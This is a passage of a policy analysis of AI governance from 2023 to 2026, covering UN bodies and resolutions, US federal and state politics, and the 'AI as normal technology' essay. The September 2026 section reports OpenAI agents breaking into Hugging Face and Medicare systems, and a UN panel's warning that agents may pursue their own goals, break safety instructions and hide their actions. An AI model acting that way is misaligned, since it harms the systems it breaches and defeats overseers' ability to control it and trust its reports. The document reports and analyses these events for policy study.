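In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI. The United Nations picked its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. They included Birhane, Nelson and Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute who fears an AI catastrophe, also joined. Members from AI companies included James Manyika of Google, who was one of the two chairs, and Mira Murati, then at OpenAI.

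In May 2024, UN staff surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. They asked the experts how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The advisory body published the results in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The averages below are on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The "Western" group is western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye.

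| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Western average | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality, such as concentrated wealth and power | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by criminals or terrorists | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of control | Under 50% | 2.95 | 3.28 |

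The survey gives the skeptics only limited support. Loss of control came near the bottom, but the 18-month limit made that likely, since an expert who expected a catastrophe in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned". The survey is better evidence about what worried people in 2024 than about which risks are largest. The UN also found many of the respondents through its own networks.

Experts from outside the West were more concerned about loss of control than Western experts were, although politicians and critics often treat it as a worry of rich countries. The gap was among the largest for any harm, and larger than the gap on discrimination. A lack of concern among experts from developing countries therefore would not explain any neglect of loss of control in UN documents.

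### What the advisory body recommended

The body's members called trying to list every AI risk "a fool's errand" and proposed asking who is at risk instead. A ministry that starts from "risk to safety" might test whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, while one that starts from children would also ask whether the chatbot is addictive, what it does with their data, and whether it works in their language. The body's list of vulnerabilities covers individuals, society, the economy and the environment. It includes both the underuse of AI and "technosolutionism", so it reflects the concerns of both development officials and critics of present harms, but it has no entry for people losing control of AI.

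Three of the seven recommendations were about sharing AI's benefits: a network to train people, a global fund, and a framework for data. The others were a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, and a small UN office. The members also counted how many countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly developing countries, had joined none.

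Birhane could have accepted most of the report. Loss of control came up mainly at the end, where the members discussed whether the world needs an AI agency with powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They advised against one for now, partly because governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. But they suggested reconsidering if developers were about to build systems that nobody could control or contain, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". Tallinn could have accepted this passage, in which the members also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to emerge.

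The members published the report as a majority consensus, so nobody outside the group can tell who wrote which part. The question about who is at risk is close both to what ethics critics had long asked and to the promise to "leave no one behind", which governments made in 2015 when they adopted the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

### Four texts, mostly by consensus

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote on March 21, 2024. The United States led the negotiations, and more than 120 other countries sponsored the text. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said when introducing it that AI posed "existential, universal challenges", according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. Her example was deepfakes that could undermine political debate.

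The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) lists closing the digital divides between and within countries as its first commitment. It also calls on governments to stop using AI that cannot comply with international human rights law. The risks in its preamble include discrimination, damage to information, accidents and malicious actors, but not loss of control.

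The resolution's wording is the best evidence that AI ethics researchers influenced a UN document. It encourages "notice and explanation", "human decision-making alternatives" and efforts to combat "algorithmic discrimination". Three of the five principles in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights are titled "Notice and Explanation", "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback" and "Algorithmic Discrimination Protections". Nelson's office had published the Blueprint 17 months earlier, and the same administration then led the talks in New York.

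The resolution's preamble cites UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's own work on human rights, but not the Blueprint. Those two sources would have brought human rights into the resolution even without the Blueprint. The American scholars more likely influenced which protections it named. Their influence had little practical effect, because the resolution is not binding and offers human alternatives only "where appropriate and relevant".

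China led the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on July 1. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The resolution is almost entirely about development. It describes poverty as the greatest global challenge and calls for richer countries to provide training, money and technology. It has a few lines on human rights and one clause on algorithmic bias, and it doesn't mention loss of control.

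The Chinese text also includes a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which concerns the treatment of companies rather than people. China had an obvious interest in that phrase and did not need academic skeptics to suggest it. Its ambassador used the occasion to criticise a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI.

Heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on September 22, 2024. They agreed to promote AI literacy and, as Onmanorama (2026) notes, to create a scientific panel. In a passage quoted in the panel's later report, they promised "human oversight of technology" in ways that advance development and human rights. Both sides could support that phrase because they may read it differently. An ethics critic may think of a caseworker who can reverse an algorithm's decision on benefits, while someone who fears catastrophe may think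 of an engineer who can switch a system off.

The advisory body had recommended a panel and a dialogue, but its final report came out the same month as the Compact, too late to have been the main source. Its members had more chance to influence negotiators earlier, when they published an interim report in December 2023 and briefed governments on their work three times between January and April 2024.

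On August 26, 2025, the Assembly carried out the promise with resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss the panel's findings. The panel may describe evidence and scientific disagreements, but not prescribe policy. The resolution therefore left the choice of whether to focus on present harms or catastrophe largely to the panel's members.

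### Experts or the majority?

Development would very likely have been prominent even if Nelson, Birhane and Dignum had refused to join the advisory body. Developing countries had been asking for technology and training for decades, and the UN had organised much of its work around the Sustainable Development Goals since 2015. Despite their rivalry, the United States and China both put digital divides at the start of their resolutions, presumably because they wanted support from the same countries. The New Delhi summit later produced a similar declaration without the advisory body.

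The majority explanation also has limits, because the Assembly adopted the American resolution without a vote. Developing countries influenced the text through bargaining, and governments that wanted something else could have held out for it. None seems to have insisted on including loss of control, not even Britain, which had made it central at Bletchley and sponsored the American text.

The majority also had less influence over proposals that cost money, because it could get its priorities into a resolution more easily than it could make rich countries pay for them. Governments created the panel and the dialogue, which are fairly cheap. But in July 2026 the global fund, which poor countries might have valued most, was still only a proposal from the Secretary-General.

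Birhane's argument about dependence appears in UN documents. The advisory body listed "technological dependency" as an economic vulnerability, and the scientific panel later warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing control over its standards and safeguards. Her paper is one of many possible sources for the argument. She was not on the scientific panel, and governments of poor countries had complained about dependence on foreign technology long before 2020.

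### A panel led by Bengio and Ressa

The panel first met in March 2026. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. Eight are from African countries, compared with two each from the United States and China. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Another member, Joëlle Barral, helped write the French AI Commission's report, which was reassuring about catastrophe. No one from the advisory body is on the panel, so Nelson, Birhane, Dignum and Tallinn lost their formal role.

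The members published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. Most of it would have fit the old UN agenda. Of its eight main findings, four are about concentrated control of AI, unequal access to it, or the conditions poor countries need to benefit from it. A fifth is about human rights and includes an estimate that people have made sexualised deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries. A sixth is about disinformation and persuasion. Only two mainly concern the testing and control of advanced AI.

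The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Both findings were much more alarming than anything in the 2024 texts. According to the panel's website, the central warning of its *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Reuters also led with the danger, in a story that The Express Tribune ran as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

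This time the wording suggests the influence of people who worry about catastrophe. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", meaning that officials need evidence to act but may get it too late. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* had used the same phrase in January 2025, while the advisory body had made a similar point without the phrase. Bengio is only one of the panel's 40 members, but a chair has unusual influence over a report, and the phrase is distinctive enough to suggest that he used that influence.

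The chairs also emphasised different things. In statements quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, while Ressa said the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Her point is closer to the ethics critics' complaint about corporate power.

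Salvaggio (2026), a present-harms critic, objected in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. He agreed with a later line in the report that blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", but thought the definition undermined it. Bender had made much the same point to Congress in 2023. The objection matters for law because a regulator who thinks of AI as acting by itself may find it harder to decide whom to fine. But the panel also wrote that liability rules should take account of who has operational control.

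The report gives a practical reason to combine development with safety. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may miss local forms of crime, such as a mobile-payment scam in an East African language. A country with no experts of its own may not notice these failures, so training people there to test AI serves both development and safety.

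Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The second is due in New York in May 2027, when the panel will present its next annual report.

### September 2026

The panel's next publication dealt only with loss of control. On September 21, as world leaders gathered in New York, it released a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, is capable of acting on that goal, and runs in an environment that lets it do so. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said all three had now occurred at once outside a laboratory.

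The panel wrote that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, a point LeCun would also make a month later. But it saw a more serious possibility, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. LeCun's remedy of engineering better enclosures would help less against agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against being reassured by the uncertainty about whether one will happen.

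The Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, when China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. In September 2025, Bengio briefed the Council alongside Guterres and the computer scientist Yejin Choi. At that meeting, Guterres spoke of existential threats, especially from military misuse, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

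In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident, told the Council that it did not matter whether people put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or 0.1%, because "none of these levels are remotely acceptable". He added that developers should not train a model without an extremely strong case that humans could keep it under control. Bryant (2026), in *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*, wrote that the meeting attracted more attention than most of the leaders' speeches. The same week, Australia disclosed that OpenAI's agents had also broken into its Medicare system in June.

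Some officials who had worked on present harms now spoke about catastrophic risk too. On September 7 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, he also complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over the technology, and asked the countries that develop AI to agree on things it must never do. Nelson had taken a similar position in 2023.

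The UN had the same members in 2026 as in 2024, so its developing-country majority can't explain why loss of control became so prominent. The OpenAI incidents are a better explanation. Bengio's place on the panel probably mattered too, because the UN already had experts ready to interpret the incidents. But neither the panel's brief nor the Council meeting committed governments to anything.

The American position had changed more than anyone else's. In 2024 the United States had asked the Assembly to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to help poor countries catch up. Sinha reported that President Trump, in his speech to the Assembly in September 2026, described AI as a race and said that whoever won it "wins". Trump also asked people to call the technology "super intelligence". When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced that the two presidents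 had agreed to use the new name. Bryant found little else of substance on AI in the results of their meeting.

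## Why did some skeptics gain and others lose in Washington in 2025?

Party politics mattered more than the quality of the arguments in determining which skeptics the Trump administration listened to. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the government adopted most of the innovation-first skeptics' conclusions: no licences for AI models, support for open weights and fewer rules. The AI ethics critics had objected just as strongly to policy built on fears of extinction, but officials began deleting the critics' vocabulary from federal documents and cancelled research grants in their field. The critics kept some influence in Congress and the states. In July they were part of a coalition that won a Senate vote 99 to 1 against the White House and several of the largest technology companies.

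### From a newsletter to the White House

Biden had hired scholars of algorithmic harm to work on AI policy, while Trump's advisers came mostly from the technology business. Sacks, who has since left the post, was a venture capitalist. Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, had been an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data, and had worked on technology policy in Trump's first term. These advisers already knew the argument that rules can burden start-ups and didn't need academics to make it for them.

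Dean Ball was closer to an outside expert. After a decade at think tanks, he started a newsletter on AI in January 2024 and became known as an early critic of SB 1047, though he softened his criticism as legislators amended the bill. He also wrote the paper on private governance, in which he doubted whether technology companies lobby for regulatory moats. In *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained how he got into government. A week or two after the 2024 election, he published a list of policy proposals. People he knew who were joining the administration contacted him, and he was soon talking to Kratsios, who offered him a job.

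Ball spent four months at OSTP and was the organizing author of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. He told Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* how ideas entered it:

1. He brought most of them with him. He had done most of the research before he joined, because White House staff have little time to develop ideas. By late April the draft was about three quarters of the way to its final form.
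2. The public sent a little over 10,000 comments. Ball found a few extremely useful, especially on electricity for data centres. Dairy farmers wrote too, but he dropped a planned section on agriculture because he had too few recommendations he believed in.
3. Each agency approved only the recommendations that concerned it. Ball feared that a full review would cause leaks and delays. He used AI to predict the agencies' objections.
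4. When agencies wanted conflicting changes, the person who "held the pen" decided. For most of the process that was Ball.

A commentator with finished proposals and the right contacts in November 2024 had a much better chance of influencing the Plan than someone who sent in a comment the next spring. Ball's proposals became federal policy because of the election result. He said he would have published the same ones if Kamala Harris had won, but with less hope of seeing them carried out.

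This is Ball's own account, and former officials have reason to overstate their role. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* names Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, as the Plan's official authors. Ball also said that Trump's objective for the Plan was simply American dominance in AI, and that a staffer's job is to carry out the president's wishes. The Plan would very likely have favoured deregulation and open models without Ball.

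### What the Plan kept and what it removed

The Plan gave the innovation-first skeptics nearly everything they wanted on regulation. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". It told agencies to look for rules to repeal and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it money for AI. It also asked for a review of whether the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden had overburdened AI companies. *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*, from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the Plan relied on steps the executive branch could take on its own. Sacks had summed up the approach as "let the private sector cook", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

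The Plan was less dismissive of frontier risks than Sacks or Vance had been. It admitted that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and it proposed a defence research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. CAISI would test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Institutions receiving federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rule instead of trusting the institutions' word.

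Ball may deserve some of the credit for this. In November 2024 he wrote about how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously, and in 2025 he still thought Republicans would understand the case for keeping AI under human control. If he influenced these passages, a commentator known for opposing a safety bill helped keep frontier risks in federal policy. But the reason stated in the Plan was that American models were the most advanced, so the dangers officials found in them would show what foreign adversaries would soon have.

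The Plan treated present harms unevenly. It proposed to study AI's effect on jobs and to retrain workers, but it directed NIST to remove all references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI risk framework.

In August 2026 NIST was still working on the revision, and its website's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) still warned that AI without proper controls could worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes". The framework is voluntary, so deleting that warning would not stop a bank from testing its lending model for racial bias, but an employee who wanted the bank to pay for the test would have one less federal document to cite.

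### "Woke AI"

On the day the Plan came out, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only large language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). His main example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers.

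The order's definition of "DEI", reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), includes the concepts of unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, which ethics researchers use. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini put "intersectional" in the subtitle of a study of face-analysis software because they had compared its errors by sex and skin colour together. The software failed most often with darker-skinned women, and separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated their error rate. Trump's order did not forbid such studies, but it classed the concept behind them as part of an ideology that "poses an existential threat to reliable AI".

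The order's requirements were milder than its language. OMB had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies would then add the two principles to their contracts. A company that broke them and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time could lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. But companies could show that they were neutral by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. OMB could also exempt national security systems.

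Like the ethics critics, Trump thought that developers build values into a model, that users may not notice them, and that companies should disclose more about how their models work. This view doesn't fit Ng's advice to regulate applications and leave models alone. Trump probably didn't take the idea from the critics, because conservatives had for years accused technology companies of hidden political bias.

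### A safety institute without "safety"

The Commerce Department had already renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the change on June 3, and in it Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The renamed institute would defend American companies against foreign regulation and examine Chinese and other foreign models for hidden security flaws.

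CAISI kept the institute's main job of testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lofgren and Newsom had both used that phrase in 2024, but it is too common to show that Commerce took it from them. The new focus left little room for dangers that skeptics called speculative, such as AI escaping human control. Even so, the skeptics gained more from the new name than from any change in the testing. In 2026 NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of the institute's consortium of outside organisations and told the consortium to focus on innovation and adoption.

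The ethics critics had little to lose at the institute, which had mostly worked on frontier models. They lost more at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic computer science.

### Cancelled grants

In April 2025 the NSF cancelled about 430 research grants worth about $328 million, according to a spreadsheet obtained by Nextgov/FCW (*NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, 2025). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, reported 402 grants worth $233 million. The NSF told Eos that it was ending awards that did not fit its priorities, including awards on diversity and misinformation. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that research against misinformation could be used to restrict free speech. He resigned within days.

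O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that one computer scientist lost a grant to study how AI could reduce bias in medical information, and that others lost funding to help people spot deepfakes. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant to teach people about AI. She told Miller and Zimmer (2025) that she had thought this one was "totally safe". She had some reason to, since Trump signed an order promoting AI education in schools the same month.

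By April 2026, DOGE had terminated 1,752 NSF grants worth about $1.4 billion (Griffin, 2026, *DOGE Terminated 1,752 NSF Grants Worth $1.4 Billion*). Most had nothing to do with AI ethics. The NSF's education division lost 839 grants worth $888 million, nearly two thirds of the money, while the social, behavioural and economic sciences lost 320 grants worth $91 million. Research on bias in AI was probably a small part of the total, though losing even a few grants can close a small research group.

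The critics do not seem to have lost grants because of their views on AI policy. DOGE and the NSF were looking for grants on diversity and misinformation in every field. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a cell biology grant that was cancelled, apparently only because it mentioned the "diversity" of the cells. Ethics researchers would very likely have lost the same grants even if they had never commented on extinction.

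### Ninety-nine to one

The critics did better in Congress. In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Microsoft and Meta made it their top priority, and Kratsios and Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). A later Senate version used federal broadband money to pressure states.

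On May 19, about 140 organisations signed a letter against the ban on state AI laws, published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories included Gebru's DAIR and Data & Society, but also Encode AI, which had sponsored SB 1047. They warned of algorithmic discrimination, chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors, deepfakes and biological weapons. Groups that disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI could sign the same letter because the ban threatened both laws on present harms and laws on catastrophic risks.

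The signatories also used the administration's own guidance to argue against the ban. They pointed out that it would block state laws on "high impact" AI, although OMB had just told federal agencies to guard against harm from such systems. Many of those safeguards came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so the Blueprint had supplied part of an argument that opponents of the ban could put to Republicans.

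Civil-rights groups sent the Senate a similar warning. The Leadership Conference's *Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate* reported that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black. But Democrats held 47 seats, so they needed at least four Republican votes to remove the ban.

Republican opponents of the moratorium mostly gave other reasons. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worried about children, working families and the constitutional role of state legislatures, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Seventeen Republican governors also objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. A separate coalition of 77 groups, led by the children's advocates at Common Sense Media (2025)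 and three other organisations, also campaigned to protect children.

Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* explains that the compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost.

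Cruz blamed the ban's defeat on several opponents, including China, Gavin Newsom and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to "mandate woke AI", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Blaming a group for a defeat credits it with influence, but Cruz had an obvious reason to blame the left, and he left out the Republicans who had opposed him. The ethics critics helped build a broad coalition, but the deciding votes came from people worried about children, musicians and states' rights, and the ban would probably have failed even without DAIR or Data & Society.

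### State laws and the December order

The vote saved many state AI laws and proposals from the ban, including 20 existing laws and 30 proposals in California, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The law closest to the critics' agenda was Colorado's, passed in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination when using AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. In 2025, Colorado's legislators kept the law but postponed its start from February to June 2026 after businesses complained about the cost.

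Laws on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, moved faster. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies to tell users they are talking to a chatbot if they might mistake it for a person, to respond properly to talk of suicide, and to remind children to take breaks. Bender and Gebru had warned in "Stochastic Parrots" that people would read meaning into a machine's fluent text. But the law more likely passed quickly because parents sued chatbot companies after their children's deaths.

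The White House kept trying to override the states. In late 2025 Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to a defence spending bill, and more than 250 organisations signed another protest letter organised by Demand Progress. Congress left the ban out. On December 11 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on that list could lose some of their broadband money. The order could not repeal any state law, so Trump also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would override them.

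In his order, Trump criticised Colorado's discrimination law by name, saying it might force AI models to give false answers, but he also told Sacks and Kratsios to leave state child safety laws alone. The administration had conceded to the arguments that persuaded Republicans in July and attacked the law that ethics critics cared about most. Advocates seem to have concluded that child safety arguments worked better. When Demand Progress later opposed a preemption bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, its adviser began with chatbots that had flirted with children and pushed minors towards suicide.

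### AI Now talks about money

Sarah Myers West of AI Now had spent years warning about surveillance and discrimination, but when she testified to the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026, she based her argument mainly on debt, prices and jobs (West, 2026, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*).

West mainly argued that ordinary people would lose money if the AI boom went wrong. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year before, and companies were increasingly borrowing to build. Some used separate legal entities whose debts did not appear on their own balance sheets. West pointed to a data centre for Meta in Louisiana, financed partly by a fund in which the state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania had invested. If Meta's investment in AI failed, retired teachers and police officers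 could lose money. She cited an estimate that a crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth.

West thought the public could also lose if the boom succeeded, through higher electricity bills and lost jobs. She asked Congress to investigate how the companies financed their data centres and to stop what she called a bailout already under way. In her view, the bailout included a $1 billion federal loan to reopen a nuclear plant that would power Microsoft's data centres.

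West was still arguing about present harms, but she had dropped the words that Trump's officials were deleting. A Republican senator who disliked talk of systemic racism might still worry about pensions. Her argument also does not depend on AI being overrated, since even a very capable technology can bankrupt investors who overpaid for it.

West's testimony is good evidence that he had access, but not of much more. The other three witnesses came from an industry group and two conservative think tanks, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, warned at the hearing that the public could be "left holding the bag". But she had been questioning the administration about a bailout since November 2025, so West did not give her the idea. Warren's own summary, the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren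 Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), put the danger of advanced chips reaching China first.

### Party, industry or China?

Some skeptics may have gained influence while others lost it because of their ties to the two parties, support from the technology industry, or how well their advice suited a race with China. The decisions made in 2025 help distinguish between these explanations.

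| What happened | Party alignment | Industry backing | Competition with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer federal rules, support for open models | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Removal of references to diversity and misinformation | Fits | Poor fit: companies got new contract terms | Poor fit |
| Continued testing of frontier models | Poor fit: Biden had started it | Partial fit: the tests were voluntary | Fits |
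| Cancelled research grants | Fits | Poor fit | Poor fit: they paid for American research |
| Defeat of the ban on state laws | Partial fit: Republicans were divided | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Party alignment best explains why the ethics critics lost. Several had worked for Biden, and they used terms that Republicans had come to associate with Democrats. Neither industry nor China gave the administration much reason to cut research on deepfakes or to edit a voluntary framework.

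The innovation-first skeptics' gains are harder to explain because the Republican Party, industry and competition with China all favoured them. Any one of these might have been enough to produce light regulation, so it probably didn't depend on Ng and other academics. Industry backing looks like the weakest factor, because Microsoft and Meta lost badly on the ban once Republicans were divided. Competition with China best explains why the administration kept testing models for dangers that Sacks preferred not to discuss.

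The explanations conflict over science funding and immigration. Li had long campaigned for a national computing resource for academics, and the Plan supported a "lean" version of it. But in 2025 Trump asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half, and Congress refused most of the cut. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which universities and technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Ng had warned in his newsletter that summer that cutting basic research and turning away talented immigrants would make the United States less competitive in AI. His advice suited a race with China, and many technology companies agreed with him about immigration. But Trump had promised voters less immigration and less government spending, and Ng had no more success with the White House on these questions than the ethics critics did.

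## How far has "AI as normal technology" reached policy?

The phrase "AI as normal technology" has reached Congress, the World Bank and think tank reports, but mostly through witnesses and commentators rather than officials who can make policy. Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay on April 15, 2025, when the Trump administration had already revoked Biden's AI order and was drafting its own plan. The White House later did several things the essay recommends, mainly those that industry also wanted, but did much less about the ones that needed money or new laws.

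### From a model to its effects

People who talk about AI progress often run three things together. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates methods, such as large language models, from applications, the products built on them, and from adoption, when people and organisations start using those products. Each moves at its own speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades. When Narayanan presented the Knight First Amendment Institute essay in a lecture at the World Bank, he divided adoption into two stages:

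| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Applications | A tool that writes code | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People who build simple apps with AI | Users take time to learn |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

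One of the essay's examples, quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After an experience like that, a hospital will test the next program for longer, however capable its model is.

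Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". A hospital can refuse a product, a regulator can demand a trial and an insurer can raise its premiums, so society has many chances to change the outcome. They think this would still hold if AI began to improve its own design, because most of the obstacles lie outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human intentions, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A reader can reject this argument about safety and still accept what they say about the economy. They made the gap between the two arguments clearer in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), where they conceded that an attacker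 does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal using AI to break into a hospital's computers does not need to train staff or get a committee's approval. Slow adoption therefore does not protect against misuse, and they rely on better defences instead.

### Prepare, don't restrict

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophes. The paper recommends that governments make reducing that uncertainty a goal in itself, by monitoring risks and funding research on questions such as how criminals actually use AI.

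"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, mainly recommends resilience, which it defines as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". This includes protecting democratic institutions, building technical expertise in government, and taking measures that would help however AI develops. For example, email filters, browser warnings about dangerous websites, and staff training protect people from phishing without restricting who may write an email. Governments can guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who never use AI.

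"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, which means restricting who may hold the technology. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive, and it worked as well as it did partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. If restrictions are the main defence, one discovery that makes training cheaper could spread a dangerous ability to everyone at once, before anyone has prepared. The paper also expects restrictions to escalate from licences to limits on open-weight models and then to control over published research. It cites the example of encryption, which online banking now depends on. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software but eventually rolled those controls back.

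In the May 2026 essay they named three features that make a government measure "extraordinary":

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a stranger misuses.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency declaration.

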